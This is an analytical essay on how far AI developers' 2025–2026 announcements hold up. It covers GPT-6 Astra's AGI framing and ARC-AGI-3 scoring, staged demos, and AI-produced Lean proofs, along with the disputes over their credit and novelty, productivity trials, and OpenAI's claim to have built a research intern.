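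The launch of GPT-5 was a disappointment. Fortune (2025) wrote that the model "landed with a thud" and described it as a set of incremental improvements. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Ben Goertzel, who helped coin the term, called GPT-5 impressive but nowhere near AGI, because it lacked real understanding, continuous learning and grounded experience. Newsio (2025) reported that within days of the launch, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was playing down the term on CNBC. GPT-5's scores were about as good as OpenAI said, at least on GPQA. The disappointment came from the expectations that OpenAI and others had raised around those scores.

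### What OpenAI claimed for GPT-6 Astra

Thirteen months later, OpenAI made a bigger claim in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September 2026. The post's slogan, "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", only ranks Astra against other models. OpenAI also said that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, meaning it scores so close to the maximum that the test can no longer measure progress, but did not call Astra AGI.

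In the press briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quoting The New Stack). When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer had contractual consequences, as it once had under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The briefing ended with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reported that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified.

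In an interview with the Sources podcast, Altman called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" (Information Age, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026). The interview was due out on 1 September, two days before the launch (Sources, *Trailer*). Yet at a preview for important customers, Altman predicted that Astra would be the first model to invent new things that matter, and called that "a very AGI-like thing" (Axios, *Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026).

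Brockman's claim is hard to disprove, because an era has no sharp beginning, "not unreasonable to feel" describes a feeling, and users get the final decision. The audience heard a firmer claim. Franzen opened a report on the launch by saying that, according to OpenAI, Astra likely marked the onset of AGI. Four days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, a chipmaker and major OpenAI partner, wrote that "AGI has arrived". This contrast comes close to what LaCroix and colleagues call glosslighting. Siegler thought that AGI had become a marketing term and that OpenAI lost nothing by using it as one.

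### What ARC-AGI-3 measures

The launch's best evidence of general ability was ARC-AGI-3. It consists of small turn-based games on a grid of coloured cells. Players get no instructions, so they have to discover both the rules and the goal by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains the scoring. For each level that a model completes,

level score = (actions in the human baseline ÷ actions the model took)²

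with a cap slightly above 100% for models that beat the baseline. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Levels that the model doesn't finish score zero, and later levels count for more.

The total is therefore not the share of games a model solves. A model could score 62.7% by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline, or by matching the baseline on most levels and failing the rest.

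The human baseline needs the same scrutiny as the bar exam percentile. The foundation tested each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two finished, which is what it means by saying that humans can solve 100% of the games. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. This excludes people who got stuck, so the baseline is harder to match than an average person's performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

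OpenAI used a fairly demanding comparison group here. The definition of efficiency is weaker because it counts only moves in the game, and a model can think for any length of time between moves.

### Two harnesses, two scores

ARC Prize tested Astra on 55 games that it keeps off the internet and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The 62.7% score comes from its standard harness, and the 99.9% score comes from what it calls the Provider Adapter harness.

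The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. It discards the model's hidden reasoning after each move and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that a developer has built for its own model. For Astra, it kept the hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories.

Astra's score also depended on its effort setting, but only with the standard harness.

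| Effort setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI reports the best result at any reasoning effort, but that made little difference here because every score with the Provider Adapter harness is above 96%. Memory made far more difference than extra reasoning. Astra with memory at its lowest effort setting scored 34 points higher than Astra without memory at its highest.

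The standard harness is better for comparing models, but the Provider Adapter harness seems fairer for comparing a model with people. A person playing a game remembers the plan behind the last move, and wiping that memory after every move would make a human player worse too. The foundation believes that a future AGI should still be able to solve the games with the standard harness, which is also reasonable because the model can write down whatever it will need. Astra did write compact notes in its own algebraic shorthand, but they evidently didn't preserve enough.

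Astra's other headline result, using fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, also comes from the Provider Adapter harness. On average, Astra needed 51.7% fewer actions per level. OpenAI's launch post quotes Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, giving the 96% figure and describing the result as "effectively reaching human parity". The quotation doesn't mention the harness.

The 99.9% run matched humans in actions but cost more, at $18,817, or about $340 a game. The foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

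In April, the foundation's policy would have kept a score like the 99.9% off the official leaderboard. It excluded harness-assisted scores because of results from harnesses that researchers had built around a few public games. With one such harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but it scored 0% on another game with or without the harness. The harness evidently contained strategies for particular games, not general ability. OpenAI argued in July that keeping reasoning and condensing history were different, because its ordinary products use both. According to Noqta, François Chollet, who co-founded the foundation, would similarly ban harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but allow general settings available to all of a developer's API customers.

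The ARC Prize foundation accepts donations from AI companies. In its testing policy, it promises to disclose these donations and not let them influence its methods. It published the 62.7% beside the 99.9%, which is some evidence that it keeps this promise.

### Where the 7.8% came from

OpenAI's launch table lists ARC-AGI-3 scores of 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. Sol's score came from the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every move. The Decoder had reported this in the summer, and OpenAI had complained about it in a July post. In that post, OpenAI reported that its two settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

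So the row compares Astra with memory to Sol without it. Readers can learn from a footnote that Astra ran with OpenAI's harness, but not that Sol's score came from a different one. Opus 5's score almost certainly came from the standard harness too, since the foundation posted it in July, before it announced it would report both kinds of score.

With the standard harness for both models, the gain from Sol to Astra is about 55 points instead of 92. With memory for both, the gain is uncertain, because OpenAI tested Sol with memory only on the public games. If the settings roughly tripled Sol's score on the private games as well, Sol would have reached about 22%, and Astra's gain would be about 77 points. Either gain is very large for one generation of models, so OpenAI did not need the mismatched comparison to show a major improvement.

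Some reporters noticed part of this immediately. Willison gave both of Astra's scores, and Franzen warned on launch day that the harnesses might differ. Franzen also pointed out that Nvidia had reported 100% on the 25 public games in August, using an elaborate system built around a model. That result is weak evidence of general intelligence, because the foundation has released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

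Astra's lead did not last long. By 17 November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, without naming the harness. The best score had been 0.5% when the benchmark was released in March. If Astra's score is taken to mean that AGI has arrived, then at least three companies had built AGI by mid-November.

### Two indices that disagree

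Astra's results on broad measures of ability give mixed support to the claim that it brought in a new era. It set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index it was only 0.3 points ahead of Sol and 4.5 points behind Claude Fable 5.1. Techzine's *GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI’s answer to Fable, begins rolling out* called this surprising and concluded that the metrics "don't quite justify the language". It also reported that Fable 5.1 led Astra by 70 to 67 on Artificial Analysis's separate index for coding agents. OpenAI's launch table has a dash for Fable 5.1 on that index, possibly because that model was only two days old.

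Both indices can be correct, because a composite index depends on which tests it includes and how much each one counts. For example, in OpenAI's table, Astra beats Fable 5.1 by 97.6% to 87.8% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath but loses by 57.2% to 65.0% on Humanity's Last Exam. If the two tests count equally, Astra averages 77.4% and Fable 76.4%. If Humanity's Last Exam counts double, Fable leads by 72.6% to 70.7%.

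The indices also combine scores in different ways. Artificial Analysis takes a weighted average over its common set of tests. Epoch has to deal with gaps, because few models have taken every benchmark. It fits a statistical model in which

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. Suppose a is 1, an easy test has difficulty 1, and a hard test has difficulty 3. A model that scores 80% on the easy test has an estimated capability of about 2.4, while one that scores 50% on the hard test has an estimated capability of 3. A model can therefore rise in Epoch's index through strong results on a few very hard tests.

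That may be what happened with Astra, whose largest leads over Fable 5.1 in OpenAI's table are in scientific computing, exploiting software flaws, computer-aided design, office automation and advanced mathematics. Its near tie with Sol on the Artificial Analysis index is harder to explain, because Astra matches or beats Sol in every row of OpenAI's table that has scores for both, sometimes by more than 40 points. Either the index contains few of the tests on which Astra improved, or Astra gained less under Artificial Analysis's settings than under OpenAI's. Either way, which model is "most intelligent" depends on the index. Neither index can show whether Astra is AGI, because both rank models against one another and not against people.

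### Two definitions of AGI

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The ARC Prize Foundation defines it as the ability to acquire "any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

The charter's definition is about results and the foundation's is about learning, so a system could satisfy one without the other. If a company trained a model on millions of examples from each occupation, the model might outperform people at most paid work and still fail the foundation's definition, because a person learns a job from far fewer examples. A system that learned as quickly as a person but had not yet learned any trade would meet the foundation's definition and fail the charter's. The charter's "most" work is also less demanding than the foundation's "any" skill.

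Critics fault both the definitions and the tests. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney told Information Age that OpenAI's charter contains a value judgement, because wages, regulation and institutions determine what counts as economically valuable. OpenAI has also described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", and Johnson asked which humans, and smarter at what. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said that ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of intelligence, and that there would probably never be a single test for all of it.

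### The case for and against

The case for Brockman's claim starts with ARC-AGI-3, a set of games with unfamiliar rules and no instructions, where memorised knowledge helps little. Astra learned the games in fewer moves than the typical person who finished them, using memory features that OpenAI's ordinary products also have. Without those features, it still scored 62.7%, above OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average human tester, though the two figures come from different sets of games. Astra was also among the best models at software, mathematics and operating a computer, and the first that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity.

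The sceptics' own forecasts strengthen this case. Before the benchmark came out, the foundation expected AI models to remain less efficient than humans, needing many more moves even when they solved a game. In April it still judged that machines capable of highly efficient adaptation and paradigm-shifting innovation were "well outside our reach". Five months later, Astra had reached human-level efficiency on the benchmark.

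Despite this, the foundation declined to call Astra AGI. It called the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but had said when it released ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games are small and deterministic, and each has a definite end, while the real world is open-ended. Passing such a test therefore shows human-level learning for only one kind of task, though failing it is good evidence that a system falls short of the foundation's definition of AGI. Walsh was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

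The launch offered even less evidence for the charter's definition. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, two of the tests closest to paid work. OpenAI gave no human score for either, so the figures can't show whether Astra outperforms people. Every test in the launch table was also done on a computer, and much paid work is physical.

Astra's results support the strong but narrower claim that a general-purpose model with memory can now learn unfamiliar closed games more efficiently than most people. They do not establish AGI under either definition. Brockman's looser statement commits OpenAI to too little to be refuted. OpenAI could have made it testable by using the definition of AGI in its own charter. It could then have sampled jobs in proportion to the wages people earn from them, given Astra and experienced workers the same assignments, and had employers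 judge the results without knowing who did the work.

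## Claims of scientific discovery, and staged demonstrations

Developers also announce feats, such as a model proving a theorem or finding an enzyme. The value of a feat depends on the answers to four questions, each of which has to be checked separately.

| Question | Check |
|---|---|
| Is the result correct? | Verify the proof line by line, or repeat the experiment |
| Is it new? | Search the literature and ask specialists, including about unpublished work |
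| How much did people contribute? | Read the prompts, the logs and the records of earlier runs |
| Does it show what the model usually does? | Run the released model on many similar tasks and count the failures |

A claimed discovery can be correct without being new, as when a model finds an existing proof in an old journal. A result that is both correct and new may still have required specialists to steer the model, or have come only after many failed runs that nobody reported.

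### Google's Gemini video

Google launched its Gemini models on 6 December 2023 with a six-minute video. In it, a person draws a duck, plays with cups and makes hand signs while talking, and a synthetic voice comments on each action almost immediately. The video looks like a live conversation with a model that can watch and listen.

The conversation shown in Google's video did not take place. Google told Bloomberg that it had made the video by "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text". The video's YouTube description disclosed that "latency has been reduced and Gemini outputs have been shortened for brevity", but omitted the more important fact that the model had received still pictures and typed text.

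In Google's demonstration video, Gemini seems to recognise rock, paper, scissors from a moving hand. According to Google's blog post for developers, the company's staff gave the model three still pictures together, asked what the person was doing, and added a hint that it was a game.

Oriol Vinyals, one of the leaders of the Gemini project, defended the video by saying that the prompts and outputs were real and that it illustrated what products built with Gemini could look like. Even if that was true, the video misrepresented what the model could do at the time and hid the work of the people who chose the frames and wrote the hints. Google released a live camera feature for Gemini in 2025, and the video was a reasonable preview of that product, but Google had presented it as a hands-on look at the 2023 model.

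### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom, another mathematician, tracks on a website. In October 2025 a modest post on X credited GPT-5 with solving problem 339 by finding that someone had solved it 20 years earlier. The mathematician Mark Sellke then wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" and had made partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, restated this as "solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*.

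Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025) quotes Bloom calling Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". Bloom's website lists a problem as "open" if he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's researchers admitted the mistake and that most of the posts disappeared. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing".

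The error was to infer "previously unsolved" from "listed as open". Checking the proofs would not have exposed it, because the solutions may all have been correct, so catching it required someone who knew what the label on the website meant. Finding a forgotten paper that answers a question is still useful to mathematicians, and OpenAI could have announced that without exaggeration.

### What a proof checker settles

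Many of the mathematical results of 2026 came with a proof in the formal language Lean. A person or model writes the definitions, the statement of the theorem and the proof. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from earlier steps and the basic axioms. A checker also confirms that the proof has no extra axioms and no steps marked "sorry", which Lean accepts as a placeholder for an unfinished step.

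A proof that the kernel accepts is almost certainly a valid proof of the formal statement, but the kernel doesn't check whether that statement means what readers think it means. In Lean, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0 for natural numbers, because they can't be negative. Someone who forgets this can prove a different theorem from the one they intended. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean, carries a warning that people still need to verify that the formal statements match the originals.

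This hardly matters for Fermat's Last Theorem, because its statement fits on one line: no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first complete proof in 1995. It ran to 129 pages and took months to verify, and an earlier 1993 version contained an error (Bailey, 2026, *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem*).

On 4 September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude worked "largely autonomously" for 11 days, wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher whose group at Columbia University builds tools for this kind of work, had set out to test whether Claude could make progress on the proof.

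Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a competitor with a £1 million grant to formalize a proof of the same theorem over five years, checked Anthropic's proof. Buzzard compiled the code and ran a tool that tests a submitted proof against a trusted statement of the theorem. "It checks out", Buzzard wrote in Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics. Anthropic provided access to a machine large enough for the job, but that could hardly have changed the result.

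Buzzard also said that mathematically the proof "tells us essentially nothing", because Claude had followed the published literature from the 1990s and he was already 99.9% sure that the theorem was proved. Claude's argument works only for prime exponents of 17 and above, and an earlier formalization by four mathematicians covers the smaller odd primes. Buzzard was impressed that AI could now translate thousands of pages of hard mathematics in 11 days. Anthropic had claimed a computer-checked proof, not a new theorem, so here the announcement matched the evidence.

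Formalizing an old result can reveal problems in its published proof. The company Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof is spread over thousands of journal pages. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues reported a problem in one published argument and avoided it by taking a different route.

A checked proof can also be correct before anyone understands it. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who works at Anthropic, announced a formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He produced it with Claude, and the code runs to about 17 million lines, according to Huxiu's *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026). The hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the institute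 called the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" but expected that it would be arduous for people to understand the proof. Its prize rules require a proof to be correct and to have the broad acceptance that comes from understanding.

### OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof

The Yang–Mills result shows why some formal proofs need an expert committee as well as a computer. In its pure quantum form, Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists have relied on it for decades, but nobody had shown that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that its AI had proved that it is. The result is half of another Millennium Prize problem, and the other half, known as the mass gap, was still open in late November.

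OpenAI had sent the proof to five physicists, who held it back while they checked it. The delay annoyed mathematicians, and a group of nine asked OpenAI to release the proof without delay. Lausson (2026) reported the request the next day in *« Aucune raison scientifique de retarder » la preuve*.

The committee was well qualified. David Gross, its chair, won a Nobel Prize for work on the strong force, and Arthur Jaffe co-wrote the official description of the prize problem. The members relied on Lean to check the logic. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explained in their statement of 3 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, that they were checking whether the definitions and the statement of the problem matched those that physicists and mathematicians normally use.

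The committee found that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. To take a simplified example, a theorem stating only that some quantum field theory exists in four dimensions could be proved using a theory of particles that never affect one another, and Lean would accept the proof. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's construction passed them, so OpenAI was right that it had constructed Yang–Mills theory.

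The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction builds on. The result was new, but a reader of OpenAI's account could easily have given the AI too much credit for the method.

The committee's acceptance covers only OpenAI's first submission. According to KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, the material also concerns the full theory of the strong force, which includes quarks, and extensions of the Standard Model of particle physics. Those larger claims have not been accepted. On 25 November, Douglas and colleagues released everything they had not yet reviewed, marked as unassessed and with a list of known problems. According to Huxiu, even the accepted proof, which runs to 1,147 pages, mostly confirmed what physicists had long assumed.

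Five senior physicists took about a month to check one result, and OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results in October. The *Open Letter about the Mathathon*, written in protest at an AI mathematics event at Caltech, accuses AI companies of using mathematics as advertising and leaving unpaid mathematicians to verify the results. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) objects that mathematicians never asked for this work. Lean addresses part of the complaint, since nobody has to search a checked proof for a faulty step. But Lean can't detect faults like the two that the committee found in the Yang–Mills submission.

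### Who solved Navier–Stokes?

A proof checker also cannot establish who deserves credit for a proof. On 8 September OpenAI announced that its AI had proved a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The proof shows that a smooth flow can break down in finite time when a smooth external force acts on it. OpenAI released a written proof and a Lean version.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on the problem privately with Alpöge for about a year. They used Claude, OpenAI's Codex and other models, and built on research by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez Zoroa into fluids under external forces. Buckmaster said they had key results on related equations by 15 August and a first proof checked in Lean a week later. They were turning the models' arguments into readable papers when Buckmaster heard that word of their progress had reached OpenAI.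 This account comes from The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026).

OpenAI gave a different account, in which its agents started on 1 September, after the company heard rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and reached the result on 5 September. The company denied any ties to other research, according to Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*.

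Even by OpenAI's own account, the company had useful help from a rumour that someone had solved the problem. Such a rumour signals to a competitor that a solution is within reach, which makes a huge search much easier to justify. The agents' prompts and logs would show whether anything more than a rumour reached them, though the proof would be equally valid either way.

### Anthropic's enzyme discovery

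Biologists have no equivalent of Lean, so a dispute over a biological discovery is harder to settle. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. Hunt (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that the evidence was an unusual pattern in the DNA of viruses, and that as of early October nobody knew what the system does.

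Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, recognised the reported discovery and called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude while using it for their research. Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot see them, according to *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times story that ran in The Irish Times.

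Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. This complaint is separate from the one about novelty. If the Copenhagen team can show that its work came earlier, it found the system first, even if Claude later found it independently. If Anthropic's biologists told the agents where to look and what kind of pattern to look for, the discovery is weaker evidence of Claude's abilities, even if nobody else had made it.

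A literature search could not have prevented this dispute, because the Copenhagen work was unpublished. Dated records from Copenhagen could settle who was first. The claim that Claude led the discovery still rests largely on Anthropic's word, because only Anthropic has the instructions it gave the agents. An outside biologist would need to read them to judge how much of the search was Claude's own.

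### One success or many

Unlike a FrontierMath score, an announced feat usually comes without a count of failures. OpenAI tried several problems in the effort that produced the Navier–Stokes proof, and its announcement was about the one that worked. The effort also went far beyond ordinary use, with about 10,000 agents running at once for 88 hours, or as much as 880,000 hours (roughly a century) of agent time.

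Anthropic produced its Fermat proof twice, which provides better evidence on this point. The September run used dozens of agents, an internal research model and a platform called Prove2Me. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run, in which 1,000 agents on an early version of Fable 5.2 reproduced the result with general tools. This suggests that success did not depend on Prove2Me. The evidence would be weaker if the agents could consult the first proof, which was already public.

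This seems to be the run behind the 30 hours in the Fable 5.2 launch announcement. The second team finished sooner than the September run, which took 11 days, but may well have done more work in total. Its 1,000 agents would have used up to 30,000 agent-hours in 30 hours, while the September run used about 13,000 if "dozens" means 50 agents.

The best way to find out what a model usually does is to give it many comparable tasks that it can't have seen. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes such a test. Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, collected 50 problems that physicists had solved but never published, each of which would take a leading expert about a day. GPT-6 Astra got a single prompt for each problem and seemed to solve nearly 90% of them. When Raju's team showed it the human solutions to the rest, Astra pointed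 out errors in several, and the final count was 49 out of 50.

The team re-examined only the answers that had counted against Astra, which could inflate the score. The effect is probably small, because a model and a physicist working separately will seldom reach the same wrong answer to a long calculation. With 50 problems, a score of 98% is consistent with a true success rate from about 89% to nearly 100%.

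That is strong evidence that Astra's ability in physics goes beyond a few selected successes, at least on well-defined calculations. But research also involves deciding what to calculate. The physicist John Sous wrote in *Is Physics Dead?* (2026) that frontier models combine astonishing reasoning with "equally shocking mistakes", and that over a research project they drift, forget earlier work and struggle to choose the next step.

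### Should readers still discount these announcements?

Readers were right to distrust Weil's October 2025 post about the Erdős problems. It was a careless claim by an executive, and poor evidence about what the next models would be able to do. Some readers still drew a larger conclusion from it. The columnist Parmy Olson opened *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* (2025) by writing that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier". Within 13 months, AI had produced the Navier–Stokes, Yang–Mills and Riemann proofs.

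The models improved over that year, but so did the evidence that came with the announcements. Weil offered a post on social media, while the later mathematical claims came with proofs that a computer could check. Suppose a reader gives any announced theorem only a 20% chance of being right, that every correct result passes the check, and that 1% of wrong ones do. For a result that has passed, the chance of being right is

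0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.01) ≈ 0.96

The 1% is illustrative, and it must cover both the risk that the formal statement is wrong and the tiny risk that the kernel is. A confident post, by contrast, looks much the same whether the claim is true or false, so a reader who starts at 20% should stay close to 20%.

Scepticism about the other three questions has held up better. Within weeks of their announcements, the Navier–Stokes proof, the Yang–Mills proof and the enzyme all faced problems over credit or priority. A reader can now accept a theorem on the day its Lean proof passes an outside check, if experts agree on what the formal statement means. It still makes sense to wait for specialists before believing that a result is new, and for logs before believing that the AI found it alone.

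## Predictions about work and research, and what was measured

Around their launches, developers forecast that AI will soon write most software or do a junior researcher's job. No program can check these forecasts the way it can check a mathematical proof. Developers usually support them with benchmark scores, which are weaker evidence of how well AI can do such work than they appear to be.

### From scores to useful work

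*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes several ways benchmarks differ from jobs. Designers often set a benchmark's difficulty to separate new models from old ones, not to compare models with people. They prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on the test.

Scores also leave out the time people spend writing instructions and checking results. Suppose a task would take a person T hours, instructing and checking the model takes c hours, and the model succeeds with probability p. If the person has to redo failed work from scratch, the expected time is

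c + (1 − p) × T

Delegating a task to a model saves time only if instructing the model and checking its work take less time than the model's success rate multiplied by the time a person would need to do the task. For a three-hour task, that limit is 83 minutes if the model succeeds 46% of the time and 41 minutes if it succeeds 23% of the time. A benchmark measures the success rate but not the time spent instructing and checking.

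The formula assumes the checker catches every failure, which is optimistic. On 7 October 2026, a day after releasing a large batch of AI-written mathematics, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

### "90% of the code"

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. The 90% prediction had a deadline of September 2025, but Amodei didn't say whose code he meant.

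Most listeners would have taken the prediction to mean code in general, and on that reading it failed. Alphabet, Google's parent company and one of the world's largest employers of programmers, still put AI's share of its code at about half in February 2026, so AI was very unlikely to be writing essentially all code a month later either, when the one-year deadline passed.

Amodei said in October 2025 that the 90% prediction had come true at Anthropic and at some companies it works with. That may be right, but Anthropic sells a coding tool and uses it heavily, so it is far from a typical software company. The figure also depends on whether a company counts all the code AI generates or only the code engineers keep. Long, routine test files can raise AI's share without saving much work.

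Even a true 90% would not mean that programmers had become ten times faster. Suppose writing code takes up 30% of a programmer's time and AI removes nine-tenths of that. The job then takes

1 − 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.73

of the original time, so the programmer is about 1.4 times as fast. If reviewing the AI's code takes longer than reviewing a colleague's, the gain is smaller and can even be negative.

### METR's trials

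METR found such a loss in a randomised trial published in July 2025. It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for about five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided for each one whether the developer could use AI. Because every developer did tasks with and without AI, differences in skill between developers could not explain the result.

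Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

The slowdown finding is out of date, since the developers used tools from early 2025 on code they already knew extremely well. But their mistaken belief about their own speed still matters, because many productivity claims rely on users' own reports of how fast they work.

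In February 2026, METR reported on a follow-up with newer tools. Developers from the original trial now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, but METR thought the real gains were probably larger than measured. Many developers would no longer do certain tasks without AI and kept them out of the experiment, which removed tasks where AI was likely to help most.

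In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The Rundown AI points out that this was not a controlled experiment and that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative. The estimate is therefore weaker evidence about cause than the trials, but it covers the progress of a whole company, which matters more for forecasts.

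In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from METR on publicly available models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also conclude that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said on a livestream that the company expected AI to be capable of intern-level research by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028, according to The Information.

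On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the intern goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as AI that "can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled person several days. Gear Live (2026) objected that OpenAI itself had set the goal, written the definition, measured its progress and judged the result.

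The post's evidence mostly measures activity. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* noted that OpenAI had not shown that scientific output had risen in proportion to labour. Experiments per researcher had reached a record, but so had the available computing power.

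OpenAI also reported that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and that agents did very little high-level planning.

OpenAI probably met the goal under its own definition. The definition allows human direction, and "can carry out" sets no minimum success rate, so a system that finished one multi-day task in ten might qualify. But a laboratory that hired a human intern would expect the intern to finish most of the assigned work. By that standard, OpenAI's figures don't show that it met the goal.

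News coverage made the claim sound stronger. OpenAI wrote that attendance had fallen at the office hours where several teams help researchers with technical problems, and that one team had stopped holding them. Fortune (2026) reported that several teams had stopped holding office hours.

### What 46% means

OpenAI gave clearer numbers in its second *Research acceleration* post, on 18 November 2026. It estimated how often agents completed tasks from its researchers without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI gives the results for two lengths of task.

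| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Improvements in the models may not explain all of these large gains over seven months, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over and OpenAI acknowledged that the mix had changed. Success also varied greatly with the type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

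A simple case shows how much the mix could matter. Suppose researchers delegated only those two kinds of work, and the agents never improved at either. If the researchers moved from no training-run checks to 39%, the overall success rate would rise from 25% to

0.39 × 79% + 0.61 × 25% ≈ 46%

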